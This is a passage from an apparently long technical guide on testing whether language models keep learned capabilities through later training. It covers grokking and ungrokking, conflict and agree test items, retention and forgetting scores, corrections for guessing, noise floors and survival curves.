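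Removing examples was the only change here, so no new material interfered with the old. Replaying a small sample of the old data may therefore not protect a rule if training lasts long enough for the model to memorise the sample.

The critical size depends on how a network is trained, so a tester can't apply the threshold from one training method to another. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, networks that started from random weights needed roughly 2,000 equations to reach a test accuracy of about 0.7, whereas networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. They concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found that models could grok below the usual critical size when they were trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation.

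The loss can also happen when the dataset stays the same. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on the same images of handwritten digits for about 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to 0.5, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The network kept part of the ability, since chance accuracy with ten digits would be 0.1, although they describe the result as a collapse to chance. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports the same pattern, with a smaller drop when weight decay was used.

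Grokking may be rare outside such small tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that in typical large-scale training, test accuracy closely follows training accuracy, and that on other kinds of data researchers have produced grokking only by starting with greatly inflated weights. Memorisation is also easier to detect, because ordinary held-out items reveal it, whereas a shortcut may work on most of them.

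### A language model that learned a rule and stopped using it

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, observed such a case in a small language model, a transformer with 11.5 million weights trained on filtered web text for 4,400 steps. To test whether the model matched pronouns to names, they gave it the opening "Sue cried because" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. This is a conflict item, because the name calls for "she" but "he" is more common in the corpus. The matching agree item is "Tom cried because", where the name calls for the more common "he".

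In the highlighted run, the model scored 0.94 on held-out conflict items by step 925. By step 3,500 it scored near zero on them, while still scoring 1.00 on the agree items. The mix of training text had not changed and still contained examples of the rule. The reversal was not visible in the loss curve.

The score of zero on the conflict items means the model must have been choosing "he" almost every time. A model that no longer knew anything about names and pronouns would guess and get about half the items right, a baseline that retention scores have to correct for. This model could still complete the sentence with a pronoun, but it used the common pronoun instead of the one the name called for.

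Li and Sreedhar also tracked how strongly the model preferred each pronoun. Their *contrast margin* is the average difference between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" over a set $P$ of openings with a feminine cue:

$$\text{CM} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\left[\log p(\textit{she} \mid x) - \log p(\textit{he} \mid x)\right]$$

A positive margin means that the pronoun the rule calls for is more likely, and a negative margin means that the common pronoun is. The margin is measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), so a margin of 0.7 means that "she" is typically about twice as likely as "he". In the two web runs with a usable margin, the margin crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and conflict accuracy collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000, respectively. In a third run, the margin never rose high enough to pass a validity check that Li and Sreedhar had set in advance.

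This agreement in timing is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it may seem, because both measures use the same two output probabilities on the same held-out openings. An item counts as right exactly when its margin is positive, so we would expect the average margin to cross zero at about the time most answers become wrong.

The margin is useful because it shows how close the model is to changing its answers. At their peaks, the three web runs and three runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, all got every held-out conflict item right, but the margin was between 13.8 and 22.3 nats on TinyStories and only between 1.1 and 1.9 on web text. By the end of the web runs, accuracy was between 0 and 17%, but the average margin was −0.52, which makes "he" only about 1.7 times as likely as "she".

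### How often the training text shows the rule

Li and Sreedhar attribute the difference between the corpora to *support frequency*, or how often the training text contains examples of the rule. For the pronoun rule, they counted how often "she" was the first pronoun within 16 tokens of a feminine name or noun, and found 1.67 cases per 1,000 tokens on TinyStories. On web text the count was too low to measure, partly because the method counted only single-token names and the web model's vocabulary split the girls' names into several tokens. A simpler count found 4,547 cases for the rule and 9,908 for the competing pattern.

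Li and Sreedhar trained 18 models on the two corpora, using three amounts of data and three random seeds for each combination. The rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs. None of the nine web runs reached the 80% conflict accuracy that counted as survival, though one reached 77%. The amount of data affected how far the score fell but not whether the rule survived. Li and Sreedhar describe the loss as displacement, but their classification scheme labelled the three full-corpus web runs "unstable" because the scores were still changing too much at the end.

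The two corpora differ in many ways, so support frequency may not have been the cause. To test this, Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in TinyStories at three rates, left the rest of the text unchanged, and trained new models on the edited text. With 43.7% of the pronouns changed, supporting and opposing examples were about equally common. None of the three runs lost the rule outright, but only one ended above the survival threshold. With all the pronouns changed, all three runs lost the rule. The rule also disappeared at 64.5%, but Li and Sreedhar discarded that result because the edit damaged unrelated abilities in two runs.

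A similar experiment on the choice between "a" and "an" gave a clearer gradient. Li and Sreedhar changed "an" to "a" before words beginning with a vowel and trained three models at each rate.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Supporting examples per counterexample | Mean final conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
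| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

Agree accuracy stayed at 0.94 or above in every run, and average scores for pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses moved by at most 0.05. So within one corpus, changing the evidence for a rule changed how well the model followed it. But the models in the last row never learned the rule, so that row does not show a loss.

### The attempt to restore the rule

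Li and Sreedhar then tried to preserve the pronoun rule on web text by replacing some of the text with documents that pair girls' names with "she" and boys' names with "he", at up to three times the support frequency of TinyStories. No model recovered the rule while still answering the agree items correctly. One run scored 92% on the conflict items, which would have looked like a success if those were the only items tested, but it failed the agree control because it answered "she" too often, including for boys.

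The timing of the extra documents made little difference. When they all came before step 2,400, one of three runs reached a conflict accuracy of 1.00 while the documents lasted, then lost it again. When they came after step 2,800, none of the runs recovered.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that capabilities are easy to destroy and hard to restore, partly because the two edits were not equivalent. The destructive edit changed the evidence about the tested names, while the restorative edit used 24 other names, so the model had to generalise to the tested ones. Using other names stops a model from passing by memorising the added sentences, but it also makes restoration harder than destruction. Every run also started from random weights, so most of these experiments measured which rules a model ends up with after training on a given mix of text. Only the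 runs with late documents resemble an attempt to retrain a model that has already lost the rule.

There is some evidence that the rise and fall also happens in larger models. Li and Sreedhar ran the same test on saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public language models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The rule emerged early at every size but later collapsed only in models with fewer than 410 million weights, most deeply in the smallest. Nobody has repeated the edits to the training text at these sizes.

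Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions before reading the data. Of these, 22 held, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored. The failures included their theory of where the survival threshold lies, which predicted the wrong order of the rules in two tests. They also wrongly expected "a/an" to survive when supporting and opposing examples were about equal. The pronoun test had only 12 held-out conflict items, so each item accounted for more than 8 percentage points of the score. The drop from nearly all right to nearly all wrong is too large to be due to chance, even with so few items, but smaller differences between runs could be.

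### Writing conflict and agree items

To build such a test, the tester first lists the simpler methods that could produce right answers on ordinary items. These may include recalling memorised answers, following patterns that are common in the training text, and doing whatever the later training happens to reward, such as dropping carries. The tester then works out what answer each method would give on each candidate item.

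| Sum | Carrying | Dropping every carry | Looking up two-digit blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 27 + 45 | 72 | 62 | 72 |
| 2312 + 1354 | 3666 | 3666 | 3666 |
| 2567 + 1358 | 3925 | 3815 | 3825 |

Only 2567 + 1358 separates all three methods. Its agree partner is 2312 + 1354, which is just as long but needs no carry. If the model gets the partner right but answers 3815 to 2567 + 1358, length is not the problem, and the wrong answer shows which rival method it used. An answer like 4071 matches no rival on the list and suggests more general damage. The tester should therefore record each answer as well as whether it was right.

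The "conflict" and "agree" labels apply only to the rivals on the list. In the table, 27 + 45 is a conflict item for dropping carries and an agree item for looking up blocks. A model could pass every conflict item by using a method the tester didn't think of.

Each conflict item needs an agree partner with similar wording and difficulty, and the report should give the two scores separately. A low conflict score with a high agree score suggests that the model has replaced the rule with a rival. If both scores are low, the model may have lost the ability to do the task or may be having trouble with the format. A high conflict score with a low agree score usually means that the model has acquired the opposite bias, like the model that answered "she" too readily.

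Running a crude program on the items can also show whether they can be passed without the rule. Li and Sreedhar used one that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences in the training text. On TinyStories, it got all the held-out conflict items right but only 33% of the agree items. Without the agree items, its perfect conflict score would have looked like mastery of the rule, although it came from surface statistics.

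A template is a sentence frame with a blank, such as "[name] cried because". The model may memorise the usual ending of a template it sees in training, so the tester should reserve some templates and names for the test and check that neither the original nor the later training contains them. A difference between the scores on familiar and reserved templates suggests memorised wording. In Li and Sreedhar's web runs, the final scores on the two sets differed by at most 0.11, so the models had lost the rule on both.

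The next addition is a set of items that differ more from the training data. HANS is such a set for models trained on MNLI. Li and Sreedhar wrote 864 items with new sentence frames and again found the survival, the failure and the rise and fall, although they set the threshold for survival at 0.7 instead of 0.8 to allow for the change. Harder items, such as longer sums, are useful when the model gets everything else right at the handoff, because they may reveal a weakening that easier items don't.

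The tester must score every item at the handoff, since an item that the model already got wrong can't show a loss. The test also needs enough conflict items. A model that gets 12 out of 12 right could still have a true accuracy as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, while getting 100 out of 100 right raises that lower limit to 97%. These figures assume that the items are independent. The uncertainty is larger when items share a template, because the model tends to get them right or wrong together.

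### Ruling out format and unfamiliar wording

Later training can change how a model responds to a style of question without changing the rule it learned. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) measured how much the wording and format of a grammar test affect the result. It started from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 types of sentence pair, each made up of a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical version. For each type, it generated 1,000 pairs with common words, 1,000 with rare words and 1,000 with very rare words.

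Rare words made both sentences in a pair much less probable, so most models still preferred the grammatical one. The accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points when very rare words replaced common ones. Comparing matched sentences thus removes much of the effect of unfamiliar wording. In a score based on one sentence's probability, that effect would look like a loss of grammar.

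The average drop was small, but some types of pairs dropped more. The largest drops were on pairs that depend on knowledge of a specific word, such as whether a noun refers to a woman or whether a verb can be passive. One item requires "herself" after "bhikkhuni", a word for a Buddhist nun. A model that doesn't know the word can't tell which pronoun is right, even if it has the rule. When a conflict item contains an unusual word or name, the tester should check separately that the model knows it, or replace it with a common one.

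The format of a test item can affect the score more than its words do. White and Arase scored the same pairs by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences and by asking the model a yes/no question about whether each was grammatical. On the pairs with common words, the small model Gemma-4-E4B scored 78.3% by sentence probability and 56.4% by yes/no question, where guessing gives 50%. A tester who changed the format between the handoff and a later checkpoint could mistake this difference for a large loss of the capability.

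HANS creates a similar problem, because MNLI has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) and HANS has only two. The tester has to count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", or a model that answers correctly could appear to fail.

The format has to stay the same at every checkpoint, and the tester should also score the items in a second format. If the items use common words and conflict accuracy drops in both formats while agree accuracy holds, unfamiliar wording and format are unlikely to be the cause. If conflict accuracy drops in only one format, the tester should first look at how the later training changed the model's style of answering, as with Sheikh's models that no longer opened a reasoning block on their own.

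### Are conflict items a fair test?

If a test is meant to estimate how accurate a model will be in real use, filling it with conflict items makes the model look worse than it is, because users rarely send such items. If 3% of users' requests are conflict items, losing the rule lowers accuracy by 3 points, and a company deciding whether to release the model may reasonably accept that.

But an average over requests applies only to the mix of requests it was measured on. With a conflict score, the tester can use the formula for accuracy to estimate accuracy on other mixes. Suppose the model follows the rule on 20% of conflict items and gets all agree items right. A customer whose requests are 3% conflict items can expect 97.6% accuracy, and one whose requests are 45% conflict items can expect 64%. To find $c$, the share of conflict items, for a given use, the tester labels a random sample of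 real requests as conflict or agree items.

The average also doesn't show whether some users encounter more errors than others. A model that writes "he" after almost every name could score well on a corpus mostly about men and still get nearly every sentence about Sue wrong.

A more serious worry is that the model may respond differently to artificial items than to real ones. Li and Sreedhar acknowledge that both of their test sets are synthetic and leave tests on natural text to future work. The labelled sample of real requests can partly check for this problem. With $c = 0.03$, a thousand requests contain about 30 natural conflict items, enough to notice a large difference between the model's results on natural and written items. If the model handles the natural conflicts correctly and fails the written ones, the tester should suspect the written items before concluding that the rule is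 gone.

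## Scoring retention at each checkpoint

Once the test items are fixed, the tester scores them at the handoff and again at each later checkpoint. The simplest retention score is the share of the handoff accuracy that remains, after an allowance for guessing. If $A_0$ is the accuracy at the handoff, $A_t$ the accuracy at checkpoint $t$, and $g$ the accuracy a model would get by guessing, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{A_t - g}{A_0 - g}$$

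Suppose a model's accuracy on a two-choice pronoun test falls from 94% to 72%. Dividing 72 by 94 suggests that it kept 77% of its ability. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing from both scores first gives 22/44, or 50%. The retention score is negative when accuracy falls below chance. It is about −1.1 for Li and Sreedhar's web model, which had switched to the more common pronoun, and rounding it up to zero would hide that switch.

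### The accuracy matrix

Models often go through several stages of training, each meant to teach something new. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, record the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on task $j$ just after the model finishes training on task $i$. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Just after training on | Addition | Pronouns | Spelling |
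|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Pronouns | 94% | 80% | 12% |
| Spelling | 80% | 90% | 95% |

The *average accuracy* is the mean of the last row. *Backward transfer*, as a score, compares the last row with the diagonal, where each task stood when the model had just learned it. With $T$ tasks,

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

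The average accuracy in the example is 88.3%, and it would be the same if the model had never been better at addition. Backward transfer is zero because the 10 points lost on addition cancel the 10 gained on pronouns. Neither number shows the loss on addition, so someone who needs the model to add would want to see the addition column.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced a forgetting score that compares the current accuracy with the best earlier one:

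$$F_j = \max_{i < T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}$$

For addition this gives 14 points instead of 10, because accuracy had risen to 94% during the pronoun stage before it fell. For pronouns it gives −10, a gain that still cancels most of the loss on addition, so the average over the two old tasks is only 2 points.

Taking the best earlier score also biases the estimate of forgetting upward. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 90%, and the tester scores each checkpoint on a fresh sample of 200 items. Each score then has a standard error of 2.1 points. The highest of ten such scores will be about 3.3 points too high on average, so the model will seem to have lost that much accuracy when nothing has changed. With a hundred earlier checkpoints, the apparent loss grows to about 5 points. Reusing the same items removes the noise from the choice of items, but not the noise from randomness in the model's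 answers.

A matrix with one row per stage misses a skill that disappears and returns within a stage, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often and adding rows. The extra rows also show the time until loss, but each one makes it more likely that the maximum is just a lucky score. The handoff is a safer reference point than the maximum because the tester chooses it before seeing any scores. If the peak matters, the tester can use half of the items to find the best checkpoint and the other half to measure its accuracy.

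A model that learns nothing new will do well on all of these retention scores. Chaudhry and colleagues call the inability to learn new material *intransigence* and measure it separately from forgetting. A retention score should therefore appear beside the model's accuracy on whatever the later training was meant to teach.

### Counting the items that change

Gains can also cancel losses within a single task. A model that forgets fifty facts and learns fifty others gets the same score on a test of all of them. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare the answers item by item. The share of items that go from right to wrong is the forgetting $F$, and the share that go from wrong to right is the backward transfer $BT$. The change in accuracy is only the difference between them:

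$$\bar{a}_{\text{post}} - \bar{a}_{\text{pre}} = BT - F$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after the later training.

Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 pairs of publicly released models, each pair being a model before and after further training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, losses and gains nearly cancelled out in the average. After a correction for guessing, its overall accuracy was 55.1%, against 54.5% for the base model, but 10.8% of the items had gone from right to wrong and 11.4% from wrong to right. The losses were concentrated in a category labelled culture, where the model lost 25.3% of the items and gained 3.9%. In mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. The culture category has only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, so its result may not extend to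 cultural knowledge in general.

The table gives overall results for some of the other pairs, also corrected for guessing.

| Later training | Resulting model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% |
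| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning training on a small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Large-scale training on mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting below 10% low and above 20% high, and conclude that the usual ways of training language models cause less forgetting than the continual-learning literature suggests. Larger models generally forgot less. The 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1 lost 3.9% of the items, about half as many as the 7-billion version. Training on a broad mix of data also seemed to help, but these are finished models from different developers and differ in many other ways.

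Some of the transitions come from how the models were tested. The base models were given worked examples in the prompt, while the instruction-tuned models were told to reason step by step. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test that supplies most of the mathematics category, the base models answered without any reasoning, so part of Llama's gain in mathematics may come from the new prompt. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better instruction following. Answer format also affects the losses. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, and some gave a number when the test required a letter. Using another language model to extract the answers reduced the most extreme results but left the overall trends unchanged.

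### Correcting for guesses

Multiple-choice tests produce transitions even when a model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40%, with four options each. It guesses a quarter of those correctly. If it takes the test again and guesses afresh, it will get three quarters of its earlier lucky guesses wrong. The share of all items that appear forgotten is

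$$0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 7.5\%$$

On average, another 7.5% go the other way, so the accuracy stays at 70%.

Harmon and colleagues try to subtract these chance transitions. With $k$ options, wrong guesses are $k - 1$ times as common as lucky ones, so they estimate the share of lucky guesses from the share of wrong answers:

$$x = \frac{1 - \bar{a}}{k - 1}$$

They then assume that lucky guesses before the later training are independent of wrong answers after it, and likewise in the other direction:

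$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - x_{\text{pre}}(1 - \bar{a}_{\text{post}}),\ 0\right)$$

$$BT_{\text{true}} = \max\left(BT - (1 - \bar{a}_{\text{pre}})\,x_{\text{post}},\ 0\right)$$

This correction is too small for the model in the example. Its accuracy is 70% both times, so $x$ is 10%, and the formula subtracts only 10% × 30%, or 3%. That leaves 4.5% of the items looking forgotten although nothing has changed. The formula applies the overall error rate of 30% to the lucky guesses, but the model still doesn't know those answers, so it will get 75% of them wrong. (The paper's own illustration contains a slip as well. It gives "about 6%" for a test where accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, while the formula gives 8%.)

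If the model still knows none of the answers it had guessed correctly, and guesses afresh each time, the expected share of chance losses is

$$\frac{1 - \bar{a}_{\text{pre}}}{k}$$

which gives the right answer of 7.5% in the example. Subtracting this amount and then the smaller one gives a range for the real forgetting. Real models may not reach the larger figure, because they often have a favourite wrong answer and repeat it. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that seems to have changed little in its later training, shows 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% gained after the correction. If it guessed afresh on every question it didn't know, and all of them had four options, about 3% would remain in each direction.

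Harmon and colleagues also checked their results by running each test several times with different random seeds and counting only the items on which two runs agreed, both before and after the later training. A model that is guessing rarely gets the same question right twice. In the example, this check reduces the false forgetting from 7.5% of all items to 1.9% of the items that remain. Its results correlated highly with their corrected score across the sub-benchmarks, so the formula's flaw probably doesn't overturn their broad comparisons, though it matters more to a tester who wants to know whether a 4% loss is real.

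### The noise floor

Even without guessing, an unchanged model may give different answers, because language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A model that can solve a problem may therefore fail on a particular attempt. The *noise floor* is the share of items whose results change when the tester measures the same model twice.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system. This training could have damaged the models' other abilities, so they tested whether it had changed which problems the models could solve. They had the models attempt each problem five times. An open-ended mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right. For multiple-choice science questions,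 where a lucky guess is more likely, they required three correct attempts.

Across eight mathematics and coding settings, an average of 4.5% of these labels changed after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues estimated that measuring an unchanged model twice would produce 5.4% disagreement, so the results give no evidence that the training changed which problems the models could solve. A few real changes could still have gone undetected.

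The noise floor depends on the scoring rule and on how many items the model gets right only some of the time. If the model gets an item right on a share $p$ of attempts, two single-attempt measurements of that item disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The same formula holds for the other rules, with $p$ as the probability that the item passes the rule.

| Success rate on one attempt | Disagreement with one attempt | With at least one right out of five | With at least three right out of five |
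|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 48% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | under 0.1% | 2% |

The label is unstable for problems that the model rarely solves if it requires only one success, and for problems that the model solves about half the time if it requires three. A tester who needs more stable scores can record the success rate for each problem instead of a label, and increase the number of attempts.

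The tester can measure the noise floor directly by scoring the unchanged handoff checkpoint twice, with different seeds, and counting the items that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That count already includes the effect of lucky guesses, so the tester needs no formula for them. If 6% of the items go from right to wrong between the two runs, and 9% do so between the handoff and a later checkpoint, the later training accounts for losses on roughly 3% of the items.

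Despite this noise, scoring the same items each time makes changes in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 items go from right to wrong and 30 go from wrong to right. The net loss is 2 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{F + BT - (F - BT)^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.03 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

With two separate sets of 1,000 items and accuracy around 70%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, and the loss would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

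### Scores that move before the answers change

An item's score changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, but the probabilities may have been shifting for some time. Here is how this could look for 27 + 45, if the model always gives its most likely answer:

| Checkpoint | Probability of 72 | Probability of 62 | Answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 0.90 | 0.05 | 72 | 2.9 |
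| Middle | 0.60 | 0.35 | 72 | 0.5 |
| Last | 0.45 | 0.50 | 62 | −0.1 |

Accuracy on this item is the same at the first two checkpoints, although the model is much closer to dropping the carry at the second. The log-odds, which are the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the rival, fall between the two checkpoints. Li and Sreedhar's contrast margin averages such differences.

Log-probabilities also take little compute to measure, since one pass through the model gives a number that would otherwise take many sampled answers to estimate. But they can change for reasons unrelated to the capability. After instruction tuning, a model might be more likely to begin with "The answer is", which lowers the probability of "72" as the first token even though the model adds as well as before. Comparing the right answer with a wrong one in the same format removes much of this effect.

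A log-probability can also fail to show a loss, as happened when the accuracy of Sheikh's drilled model collapsed. The texts Sheikh scored already contained good reasoning, so scoring them did not test whether the model could produce such reasoning itself. The log-odds are a useful early warning for short answers, but when an answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, the tester still has to let the model write the chain and check the result.

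### Which abilities to score

The scores so far measure whether the model gets the answer right, but users may notice other changes first. For example, in *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on a general knowledge test and by 0.7% for following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

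CapTrack divides what a model does into three groups:

- *CAN* covers what the model can do under ideal prompting. It includes knowledge, reasoning, using a supplied text, avoiding made-up claims, and coping with rephrased questions or other languages.
- *WILL* covers what the model does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes, and how long its replies are.
- *HOW* covers how reliably the model carries out a request. It includes following instructions, keeping to a format, using tools, remembering earlier turns in a conversation, and citing sources.

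For the adding network, a plain sum tests whether the model can add. A question about the total on a shopping bill tests whether it adds without being told to. A request for the total in a fixed data format tests whether it gives the answer in a form a program can read. Sheikh's comparison of free and forced accuracy similarly separates the ability to add from its unprompted use.

The suite contains about 19,300 items from 28 existing benchmarks and produces 52 metrics. Language models act as judges for 14 of these. To test whether the choice of judge mattered, Thede and colleagues compared ten judges and found that the measured changes typically varied by 1.1 percentage points. They report each result as a percentage change from the model's score before training, and call a drop of more than 20% catastrophic.

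Researchers trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal and medical data with two methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one. Instruction tuning did much more damage. In a comparison designed to rule out differences in the data as the cause, average scores fell by 12.66% after instruction tuning and by 2.71% after DPO.

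Some of the largest drops after instruction tuning were in abilities that a knowledge test doesn't measure. On legal data, Llama's multilingual performance fell by up to 29.4%, and Gemma's willingness to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 54.9%. Replies became more than a third shorter in both families. Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of mathematics and code, while Qwen was stable. DPO after instruction tuning reversed some of the damage, reducing Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

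A tester should weigh DPO's advantage against how much the models learned under each method. Thede and colleagues found that two common ways of limiting forgetting, averaging the new weights with the old and training only a small adapter, also reduced what the models learned about law. To show that DPO causes less forgetting for the same amount of learning, a tester would have to compare models that had made equal progress on the new material, as Rofin and colleagues did for learning rates.

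Differences in training and scoring also make these results hard to compare with those of Harmon and colleagues, with which they seem to conflict. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting from instruction tuning and little difference between supervised and reinforcement learning. They compared released models, many of which their developers had trained on large and varied datasets. Thede and colleagues took models that had already gone through instruction tuning and trained them again on 60,000 examples, as a customer might. The two studies also scored forgetting differently. If a model starts failing 8% of the test items and starts passing another 8%, Harmon and colleagues' measure would show considerable change, but CapTrack would show none because the model's accuracy is the same.

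Percentage changes look larger when the starting score is low. A drop from 10% to 5% on a hard test counts as −50%, and a drop from 90% to 85% as −5.6%, although both models lost 5 points. Averaging these figures therefore gives extra weight to whatever the model was bad at to begin with. It also mixes losses of ability with changes that some users would welcome. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that not every change is harmful. A law firm, for example, might prefer shorter replies. Before looking at the results, a tester should decide which changes would count as losses.

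### Separating loss from useful change

Counting transitions separates gains from losses, but it doesn't show whether a loss was justified. Suppose a model learns who the prime minister is, the government changes, and later training teaches it the new name. This item goes from right to wrong on the old answer key. Sanati and colleagues argue that a measure of forgetting should count only the loss of earlier information and exclude changes of belief that new evidence justifies.

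Sanati and colleagues propose testing a model by training it on its own predictions as if they were real observations. These predictions come from what the model already believes, so they contain nothing new to it, and training on them should leave its beliefs unchanged on average. If its beliefs do change, the training procedure has lost information. The researchers call a learner that passes this test *self-consistent*.

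A coin shows how this works. A learner that follows the rules of probability exactly has seen six heads and four tails, and estimates the chance of heads as 6/10 (it started with no opinion). It now imagines one more toss and learns from it. With probability 0.6 the toss is heads and the estimate rises to 7/11, and with probability 0.4 it is tails and the estimate falls to 6/11. The average is

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{6}{11} = 0.6$$

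so the learner has forgotten nothing. Now take a learner that stores the log-odds of heads and adjusts them by gradient descent. It also starts at 0.6. With a step size of 2, an imagined head raises its estimate to 0.770 and an imagined tail lowers it to 0.311, for an average of 0.586. Its belief has drifted towards 50% without any new evidence.

For a real model, Sanati and colleagues compare the predictions before such training with the average predictions after $k$ updates:

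$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\left(q_t \,\|\, q^*_{t,k}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ is the distribution of the model's predictions about future data at time $t$, $q^*_{t,k}$ is the averaged distribution after the model trains on its own predictions, and $D$ measures how much the two differ. They call $\Gamma_k(t)$ the *propensity to forget*. They prove that, under stated conditions, it is zero for any learner that performs exact Bayesian updating, even if the learner's model of the world is wrong. In a small network that learned one set of classes and then another, the propensity to forget rose sharply at the switch. It was also above zero in networks whose training data never changed in kind, and some of these networks learned fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting.

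This definition handles the prime minister case correctly, but it is hard to use in a test of one capability. The tester has to make copies of the model, train each on different generated data, and average their predictions. The result describes how the training procedure treats the model's predictions as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the model can still add. Measuring only on sums would narrow the question, but could still miss the loss of correct addition. If the later training data contained many sums with the carry dropped, an exact Bayesian learner could reasonably conclude that this was the right way to add in such texts. Its propensity to forget would be zero, even though it no longer gave correct sums to a customer who needed them.

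## Drawing and reading a survival curve

Scores from a series of checkpoints can be used to draw two kinds of graph. A *retention curve* plots the average score against the amount of later training. A *survival curve* plots the share of units that have not yet lost the capability. A unit may be a training run, a skill or a single test item.

Suppose ten runs all score 100% at the handoff and average 80% after 500 steps of later training. Every run may have dropped to 80%, or eight may still score 100% while two score zero. The retention curve ends at 80% either way. If a run counts as lost once it scores below 75%, the survival curve ends at 1.0 in the first case and at 0.8 in the second. A company that will train its model only once faces certain but mild damage in the first case, and a one-in-five chance of losing the capability altogether in the second.

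### Units, losses and censoring

The tester should choose the unit, the clock and the loss event before looking at any scores, because each choice can change the curve.

The *unit* is whatever keeps or loses the capability. To predict whether the next training run will preserve it, the tester needs several runs as units. Two hundred facts followed through a single run give a curve for those facts in that run. One bad stretch of training can damage many of them together, so they don't count as 200 separate pieces of evidence about the next run. Daga and Ramu (2026) measured how well item-level losses carry over from one run or model to another in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*. They fine-tuned two kinds of image classifier on retinal scans and bird photographs, checked every training image after each epoch (one pass through the data), and ranked the images by how readily the model forgot them.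 Two runs of the same classifier on the same images gave rankings that correlated at 0.37 to 0.59. Between the two kinds of classifier, the correlation was 0.30 on the scans and 0.19 on the birds.

The *clock* measures the amount of later training, for example in steps, examples or tasks. It starts at the handoff.

The *loss event* is the change that ends a unit's survival, such as the first checkpoint at which a run gets fewer than 80% of the conflict items right. Here 80% is the *threshold*. A single item scored as right or wrong needs no threshold. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) tracks single items, and defines a *forgetting event* as an update after which a network misclassifies an image it had classified correctly just before. An image was *unforgettable* if the network learned it and never got it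 wrong again during training. Images that were unforgettable in all five runs made up 91.7% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 31.3% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

Toneva and colleagues did not count an image as unforgettable if the network never learned it. A tester should likewise leave out any unit that was already below the threshold at the handoff, since staying below it would not be a loss. The figures from Toneva and colleagues and from Daga and Ramu describe forgetting within one training run on unchanging data, so they don't predict losses under later training, but the definitions still apply.

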